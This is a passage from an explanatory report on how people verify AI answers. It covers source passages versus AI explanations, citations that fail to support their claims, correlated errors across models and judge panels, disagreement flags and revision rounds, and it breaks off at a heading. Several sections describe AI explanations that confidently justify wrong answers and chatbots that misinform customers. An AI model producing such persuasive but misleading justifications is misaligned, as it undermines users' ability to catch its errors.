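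Engage-to-Unlock participants were better than ordinary chatbot users at saying what was wrong with a passage once they had detected a flaw. But this comparison includes only the flaws each group found. Across all the flawed passages, the difference between 44% and 38% was not significant.

They also checked almost five minutes faster, with no significant loss of accuracy. But they had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total. The early effort might save time for someone checking many more outputs about the same material, though the experiment did not test that. Someone with a single short report would probably gain nothing.

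It is less certain that the engagement, rather than the delay alone, made people faster. Engage-to-Unlock participants checked nearly three minutes faster than the matched-delay group. However, Su and colleagues recruited the matched-delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the writing mode when they should have. Another 20 never got it because they finished too early or because their match had never unlocked it.

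People in the Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than ordinary chatbot users, but not significantly more frustration or disruption. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays on average, compared with 47% for ordinary chatbot users. Fewer than half of the 98 people who unlocked the writing mode used it.

Thinking first may also be a bad rule for people who are short of time. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues (2026), in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when they had enough time. An auditor with a week to assess a company might therefore do well to write an estimate before seeing the AI's advice. If the auditor had only an hour, writing the estimate first could leave too little time to check it or the advice.

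## Checking an answer against its source or against an AI explanation

Having the source makes an AI answer easier to check, but someone still has to find the relevant part. Software can speed this up by picking out relevant passages, or by having an AI explain whether the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. People who saw passages judged the answers about as accurately as people who had the whole document, and took less time. People who saw AI explanations were faster still, but they seem to have accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

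### Three aids for the same task

The 162 participants, all in the United States, checked facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One article describes a Scottish study in which researchers left out carrion so that predators would raid fewer nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. For each article, the AI had filled in five fields: the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect.

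The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers asked the same model to write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers people saw. One wrong answer gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of the capercaillie study.

Each group of 54 people had one aid:

- The full article, which they could search.
- The three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and its field, according to a standard keyword ranking.
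- An AI explanation of the answer.

The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Implied catch rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

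The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let d be the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. With 30% of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes f and gives

**d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.**

For the explanation group, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40. These rates are approximate because 30% is an average across participants. But Irons and colleagues also compared accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

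### What the overall accuracy hides

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.08). The explanation group missed many more errors but rejected very few correct answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

If only 5% of the answers were wrong and the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be right about 95% of the time and the passage group about 84%. But someone who accepted every answer without reading the explanation or the passage would also be right 95% of the time.

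The break-even rule from the first section gives a fairer comparison. Checking an answer against a passage takes 7.6 seconds longer than checking it against an explanation, and causes more false alarms. Suppose each false alarm wastes two minutes. When 30% of answers are wrong, passages are the better choice if a missed error sets the user back more than about 2 minutes 40 seconds. That threshold rises to nearly 20 minutes when 5% are wrong.

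People could not tell from their impressions that anything was wrong. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group had more trust in the AI that wrote the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for passages), although the answers were equally unreliable in every group.

### Why a passage is easier to judge

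A source passage gives the reader evidence for checking an answer. If the answer says Alberta and all three source paragraphs are about Scotland, the reader can see the problem without trusting anyone. An AI explanation is a second claim, which the reader also needs the source to check. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice errors.

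The experiment was a harsh test of explanations, however. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the model that wrote the answers also wrote the explanations, and it was told to justify each answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but the paper does not report how often. A model with neutral instructions might have exposed more errors, so the 40% catch rate may not hold for every kind of AI check.

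Explanations did the most harm when answers were longer. The groups were about equally accurate on the two short fields, location and technology. On the three fields that needed a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more of the answers.

People who saw the passages accepted fewer of the long answers than people who saw the full article. They were also somewhat less accurate, though that difference was not significant (p = 0.08). An answer that lists several threats may draw on paragraphs scattered through the article, and three passages might not cover them all. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject answers they could not fully confirm. For long answers, it is probably best to show the passages first, with the full document one click away.

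### A real source that does not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, as with the invented cases that some lawyers have cited in court, or because a real source does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates the two problems. Clicking the link usually exposes an invented source, but it does not show whether a real source supports the claim.

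Unsupported claims are common enough to matter. The same paper cites a 2025 benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations. When the models searched more, accuracy fell, but the links looked as good as before.

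Suppose an AI report states that feeding predators increased the capercaillie population by 130%, and cites the article on the experiment. The article is real, covers the right subject and contains the 130% figure, but that figure is the increase in chicks per hen. The population might have grown much less, since many chicks may die before they breed.

| Aid | What the reader would probably see | What it reveals |
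|---|---|---|
| A working link | A real article about feeding predators | Nothing wrong |
| The full article | The 130% figure, with the words "chicks per hen" nearby | The mismatch, and whether the article gives a population figure elsewhere |
| Passages | The same sentence, since it shares several words with the claim | The mismatch, but not what the rest of the article says |
| An AI explanation written to justify the claim | "The article reports a 130% increase after feeding, which supports the claim" | Nothing, unless the AI mentions the chicks |

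A reader who has the full article but searches for "130" and stops at the number will still miss the error, as with the wrong page of the Barclays report. The plain sentence from the research protocol, here "the article reports 130% more chicks per hen", would expose it.

The reader then knows that this citation does not support the claim, but the claim may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI search tools mix material from the pages they cite with other search results and the model's own knowledge. Some claims had support on a page the tool had found but never cited. So before deleting the population claim, the reader could look for another source, such as a count of the birds.

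### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources both separately and together. Nobody in the CSIRO experiment could see the two together. The 2025 study gave 308 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

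| People agreed with Theta | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

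Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When no sources were shown, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8, and the effect on wrong answers was not significantly different. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

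People still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when they had sources and no explanation, even though this design was the best of the four for catching errors.

The best design overall depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models usually exceed that rate on factual questions. A design can therefore improve average accuracy while letting through more of the errors it is meant to catch.

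Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002).

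The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so part of that gap may come from the questions used. Still, most people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. A checklist item such as "Do the numbers in the explanation give the stated answer?" would have caught the Brazil error without any source.

### Getting people to open the source, and to read it

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from other differences between the two groups. More worrying, people who clicked still gave the wrong answer in 63% of these cases, although the sources were mostly accurate.

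Links can also reassure people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. The researchers added no citations, one or five. Some participants got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. According to Ding and colleagues, this held even for random links, though relevant links raised trust more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

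Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. That figure overstates how often they checked the sources, because holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, even if they never opened the page.

By contrast, most participants checked the evidence in an experiment that put it within easy reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, with two evidence documents in the same window, each one click away. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

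The participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the correct ones. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, with 83% opening all of it when there was no explanation, compared with 55% and 57% for two kinds of explanation. But the explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts.

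This result seems to conflict with the other two experiments, possibly because these explanations pointed to specific parts of the evidence, which people could compare with the documents beside them. The CSIRO participants had no source to compare with, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored theirs. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for the participants, whereas a person with a deadline may be less willing to choose it. Because everyone had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much of the caution came from having it.

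A tool that shows the relevant passage beside each claim therefore looks more promising than one that adds links at the end. It would remove most of the need to click through to sources, but people would still have to read closely enough to notice that "chicks per hen" does not measure population.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

Developers usually measure how often a model is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a different measure, error verifiability, which is how well a model's justification helps a reader tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

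To calculate the score, they first have a reader judge each answer without the justification. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly. A reader then judges the answers with the justification. The score is the plain average of the reader's accuracy in the four groups, however many answers each group contains.

Two examples help explain the reason for this averaging. A reader who accepts every answer gains nothing from the justification, and neither does a reader who ignores it and repeats their first judgement.

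| Answer, and first judgement | Accepts everything | Repeats first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, rejected | 0% | 100% |
| Right, rejected | 100% | 0% |
| Right, accepted | 100% | 100% |
| **Score** | **50%** | **50%** |

Both score 50%, the same as guessing, even with a model that is nearly always right.

In one human study, 19 university students judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems without calculators or scratch paper. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. The students made 127 correct judgements out of 152 (83.6%) with the answer alone and 123 out of 152 (80.9%) with the justification. The study therefore gives no sign that the justifications helped, but it is far too small to show that they did harm.

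The students had also passed a mathematics test to take part, and could often work out the answer themselves. Weaker readers have more to gain from the justifications, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when AI models acted as readers and had to answer immediately.

Zhu and colleagues used AI readers for the rest of their tests, so those results may not carry over fully to people. More accurate models tended to give less verifiable justifications, mainly because readers had more trouble spotting their wrong answers. Training a model on people's preferences seemed to make this worse in some tests, perhaps because it makes even the justifications for wrong answers sound more fluent. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style, or making uncertain answers sound less confident, did not consistently help.

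Outside information did help. For factual questions, another model checked each statement in the justification and marked the errors in the text, which raised the score by 2.6 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. For mathematics, comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem also worked. These results fit the CSIRO experiment, since a retrieved passage also gives the reader information missing from the AI's answer.

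### Does doubt lead people to check?

Many organisations now put a chatbot, such as an airline's customer service assistant or an employer's tool for questions about leave, between people and the source. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on whether users notice these chatbots' false answers. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

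Organisations that post a warning hope that doubt will lead to checking, but the evidence in the review doesn't establish that it does. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification. Most of the studies were also done in related settings, such as AI search and quizzes, because studies of real organisational chatbots are rare.

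In other experiments, doubt and checking tended to go together. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.29). Ding and colleagues also found lower trust in answers whose citations people had checked. Neither result shows which came first, since someone who opens a source and finds an error will also trust the answer less.

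Some evidence suggests that doubt alone is not enough to protect people from AI errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

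Warnings may not protect the organisation much either. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three tasks. For example, a research tool could display a warning that it sometimes attaches a correct number to the wrong quantity, and show the cited sentence beside each figure. The reader of the capercaillie answer would then know to check what had risen by 130%.

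## Asking several models the same question

Finding the right passage in a source takes time, so some people ask a second chatbot instead. AI models often make the same mistakes, so if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all say that an office lease has a three-month notice period, their agreement is much weaker evidence than confirmation from three independent sources. In tests on law, language and essay marking, combining several models usually did no better than using the best one alone. Disagreement on a factual question is more useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong.

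### Where triangulation comes from

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. A surveyor locates a distant church tower by measuring the direction to it from two known points and drawing both lines on a map. The tower is where the lines cross. A second sighting from the first point would only repeat the first line. If the instrument is misaligned, the lines will still cross, but in the wrong place.

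Social scientists borrowed the word "triangulation" to describe studying one thing by different methods, such as comparing what people say in a survey with what their browsing records show. Matching results are probably right if the methods have different flaws, but methods that share a flaw may produce the same wrong result.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong. If they share weaknesses, it might be wrong on 60% of them.

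| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 60 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | **1.2%** | **6.5%** |

When the models share errors, they agree more often and so look more reliable, but an answer they agree on is more than five times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. Each model's own accuracy is the same in both cases. The second model catches 90% of the first model's errors when errors are independent, but only 40% when they are shared.

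Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for how often both models are wrong together:

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate models fail on exactly the same questions. In the example, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so joint errors on 6% of questions correspond to a correlation of about 0.56.

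The 40% catch rate in the example is close to one that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. On average, disagreement between the two models exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

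In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and legal experts reviewed them.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
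| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time. The majority did much worse because the models tended to choose the same wrong option. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer. That figure may overstate the problem. If it is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% for any question that only one model missed.

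The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it could help someone who doesn't know which model is best. The researchers could see Gemini's lead only because they had an answer key. But anyone who can mark the models' answers to a few dozen typical questions can find out roughly which models are strong, and would probably do better using one of those than polling all 15.

Manrique and colleagues read too much into the 98.4% when they take it as a sign that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to recover it. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, 98.7% of questions would get at least one right answer.

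Voting cannot make up for information that the models lack. Of the ten questions that the fewest models got right, two asked about a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. A sixteenth model would have lacked the same information, but someone with the resolution open could have answered the two questions about it.

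### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, though many people who consult several assume that products from rival companies will fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

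This differs from the 60% in the earlier example, which was how often the second model failed when the first did. It also affects how often agreed answers are wrong. If the two models in that example gave the same wrong answer in only 60% of the cases where both failed, the share of agreed answers that are wrong would fall from 6.5% to about 4%.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this similarity, since two good models will give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong wherever the key is mistaken. The Colombian benchmark had at least one faulty question, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and 14 of the 15 models got it wrong. But faulty keys can't easily explain why groups of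 strong models resemble each other. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Google's Gemini than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. The improvement is so small because about half of the joint errors come from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how accurate the models are. Across individual pairs, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is much better than relying on brand names.

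Shared errors also affect judgements on a scale. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On 63.4% of the assignments, the three models' marks were all above the human mark or all below it, compared with 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models tended to mark weak work too generously and strong work too harshly. Averaging their marks could not remove this shared tendency, and the average was about as accurate as the best single model at each university. But the best model varied between universities, so averaging protected against choosing a bad one.

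The three models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they were least accurate, so a marker who took their agreement as a sign of quality would have been most confident there.

Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

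These correlations can mislead because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who say 60% for every question will have perfectly correlated errors, even if 60% of the events happen. A correlation of 0.77 therefore shows that averaging the three forecasts would gain little, but not that the models share a false belief. The common lean towards "yes" is better evidence of that. The essay study has a similar problem, since an unusual human mark makes all three models appear to err in the same direction.

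### Nine judges, two votes

A correlation can be turned into a number of votes. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in survey sampling, where nine people from one household usually tell a researcher less than nine strangers would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to AI judges, which developers often use in panels to evaluate other models' output. The panel had nine models from seven companies. When they chose the better of two AI replies, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine counted as

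9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0 votes.

Five such judges would count as 1.8 independent judges. With this correlation, no number of judges could count as more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3. By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasting models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

On three other sets of questions, about how one sentence relates to another, the nine judges counted as between 2.2 and 2.5 votes. The panel's majority vote beat the best single judge by 0.2 percentage points on one set and lost to it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the others. It also lost by 2.8 points when choosing between AI replies.

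The language questions are a harsh test because many of them are ambiguous. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable but less common readings. Even on the questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, though, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 votes.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the output more random did not help and left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9, as did using only the best judge from each company.

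Asking one model repeatedly can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 graduate students who put difficult questions to OpenAI's models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times in 77% of the results, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all the results, so answers repeated at least 40 times were only slightly more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models get many more of these questions right. Agreement was more informative for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose highly consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time.

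### What an average correlation leaves out

The vote formula uses only the errors that models share in pairs, so it can give the same result for two panels that perform very differently. For example, in two panels of three models, each model might get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair might be wrong together on 10. Both panels would then have a correlation of 0.375, and the formula would give 1.7 votes for each.

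| Out of 100 questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |
| **Majority right** | **90** | **70** |
| **At least one model right** | **90** | **100** |

If models that fail together give the same wrong answer, voting raises Panel A's accuracy from 80% to 90% and lowers Panel B's to 70%. A firm that knew only the correlation could not tell whether it had Panel A or Panel B.

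Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proposes measuring how often all the models are wrong on the same question. A system that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, must get those questions wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 100% minus the share of questions that all the models get wrong.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 models in Chen's test failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. Choosing among the models' answers could therefore achieve at most 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. An estimate based only on the correlations between pairs of models put the rate of shared failure at 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. However, the automatic grader may have marked some correct answers wrong, so some of the 17 failures may not be real. The best score of 83.6% is surprisingly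 low for a benchmark on which published scores had passed 95% by early 2025.

The gap between the best model and the ceiling is also hard to exploit. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried several ways to predict which of 15 models would be right. None reliably beat using the best model every time.

Multiple-choice tests understate how often models all fail on the same question. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when given options, but all of them failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers. A panel of five AI judges marked the written answers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference fits the point about guessing on the Colombian questions. The written format is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely give a chatbot a set of options that includes the right answer.

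Combining models works better when they are about equally good. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 2 percentage points lower than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points lower on a harder set. The weaker members could outvote the strongest. When Chen limited the choice to six models of similar accuracy, combining three different ones beat combining three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. This benefit from mixing models is small and depends on knowing how accurate each one is.

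### When models disagree

Models can make the same errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, but when they disagree, at least one answer is still wrong. A second model can therefore help a person decide what to check first.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this on pairs of small open models. One model answered a question, and a second processed the question and answer. The researchers treated a low probability from the second model for the words of the answer as a warning. They scored the warnings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

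On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, the second model's warning scored 0.73 on average. The first model's own uncertainty scored only 0.59, because a model's uncertainty does little to reveal errors it makes confidently.

A simpler method is to have the second model answer the question too and compare the two answers. This takes more computing but worked at least as well:

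| Questions | AUROC of plain disagreement |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 0.78 |
| Trivia, without a source text | 0.79 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.90 |

For a flag that is either on or off, AUROC equals (1 + catch rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. A score of 0.90 therefore means the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by about 80 percentage points, and a score of 0.76 means about 51 points. Disagreement may work best in mathematics because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number.

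These averages include pairs in which the second model was far better than the first. In one mathematics pair, the first model got 24% of the problems right and the second got 90%, so a user who had both would just use the second. The flag matters more when the models are about equally good, and results for those pairs varied. On MMLU, some pairs of similar size from different companies did as well as any. On trivia with a source text, one pair with almost the same accuracy scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The researchers suggest that the flag fails when both models have similar gaps in knowledge. They did not test a checker that was weaker than the model it checked.

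Kohli's nine judges give a rough idea of how a flag would work with larger models. On one set of 1,000 language questions, the judges were unanimous on 319, and 90.9% of those answers were right. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Suppose a person reviews every question on which any judge disagrees. These figures imply the following:

| | Review where any judge disagrees | Review at random |
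|---|---|---|
| Questions reviewed | 681 | 681 |
| Panel errors among them | 251 of 280 | 191 of 280 |
| Reviews per error | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The flag has a catch rate of 90%, but its false-alarm rate is 60%, and the person still reviews two-thirds of the questions. This is only slightly better than choosing questions at random. Two models would usually disagree less often than nine, which would reduce the number of reviews but miss more errors. With any number of models, the person needs something beyond the models' answers to find out which answers are right.

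### Change the evidence or the method first

Suppose the manager uploads the lease but not the amendment. Every model that reads the lease correctly will report a notice period of three months, and all of them will be wrong. A call to the landlord's agent might reveal the amendment, even if the agent is generally less reliable than the chatbot.

A less accurate checker can be better if its errors are independent of the first model's. In the earlier example, two models with shared errors were each wrong 10% of the time, and 6.5% of the answers they agreed on were wrong. If the second model is instead wrong 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, only 2.7% of the agreed answers are wrong. However, it also raises more false alarms, disagreeing with 20% of the first model's correct answers instead of 4.4%.

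None of these studies directly compares a new source with a new model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability requires better models or answers grounded in authoritative sources, but they tested all 15 models without sources. The order below follows from the arithmetic and the kinds of error the models shared.

1. **List the ways the answer could be wrong.** For the notice period, the file might be incomplete, the model might have misread the clause, or the clause might apply only to the landlord. A check is worth adding if it would expose at least one of these.
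2. **Change the evidence.** The manager can look for a signed amendment or call the agent. It helps to ask where the agent's information comes from, because an agent reading from the same incomplete file adds nothing.
3. **Change the method.** For a calculation, this can mean solving the problem another way, as with the corners in the workshop example. For a factual claim, the manager can ask about its opposite in a new conversation. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and nobody needs an answer key to see it. A model that accepts only the false one will pass this test.
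4. **Then change the model.** The second model should be about as accurate as the first on this kind of work. Like the second nurse, it should work without seeing the first answer. An open question, such as "How much notice must the tenant give?", leaves more room for wrong answers to differ than "Is the notice period three months?"
5. **Settle disagreements at the source.** If one model says three months and the other says six, the manager should open the lease and its amendments. Asking a third model to break the tie turns the check back into a vote. If the models agree, the manager can skip the source only where a mistake would do little harm.

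## Repeated rounds of criticism and revision

Once the manager has found the amendment and its six-month notice period, they can send the summary back to the AI for correction. A round of revision can fix errors, but it can also spoil parts that were right. AI models improve their own work most reliably when the answer is easy to check. In other cases, extra rounds often add little and sometimes do harm, especially if the work was already good.

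### Four sources of criticism

Each round of iterative refinement starts with criticism of the current draft, which can come from four places:

- **The same model.** This is cheap, but it adds no information that the model did not already have.
- **A separate model.** It may notice what the first one missed, although models share many errors.
- **A person.** The manager can open the lease and knows what the summary is for, but is slow.
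- **An outside test.** Running a program or recalculating a total gives a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but only for the item tested.

### How many errors a round fixes and spoils

Suppose a share e of a firm's summaries is wrong, and an AI revises all of them. In each round it fixes a wrong summary with probability c and spoils a right one with probability b. The share that is wrong afterwards is

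**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b.**

If 30% are wrong at the start and c is 0.4, the result depends heavily on b:

| Share wrong | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 21.5% | 32.0% |
| After round 2 | 16.8% | 32.8% |
| After round 3 | 14.3% | 33.1% |
| After many rounds | 11.1% | 33.3% |

The error rate settles at b/(b + c), where each round spoils as many summaries as it fixes. In the first column, three rounds achieve over 80% of the possible improvement.

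The starting point matters too. If only 5% of the summaries are wrong, the better reviser in the table raises the error rate to 7.75% in one round, because it has so many right summaries to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for a round to help:

**c/b > (1 − e)/e.**

When 25% of the drafts are wrong, a round of revision improves overall accuracy only if the fix rate (the share of wrong drafts it corrects) is more than three times the spoil rate (the share of correct drafts it makes wrong). When 5% are wrong, the fix rate must be more than 19 times the spoil rate.

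Real loops probably do worse in later rounds than this model predicts. Early rounds tend to fix the easy errors, which lowers c for the rounds that follow. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also found that models got worse over repeated rounds at recognising the correct answers still in the loop, which would raise b.

### Can models correct their own errors?

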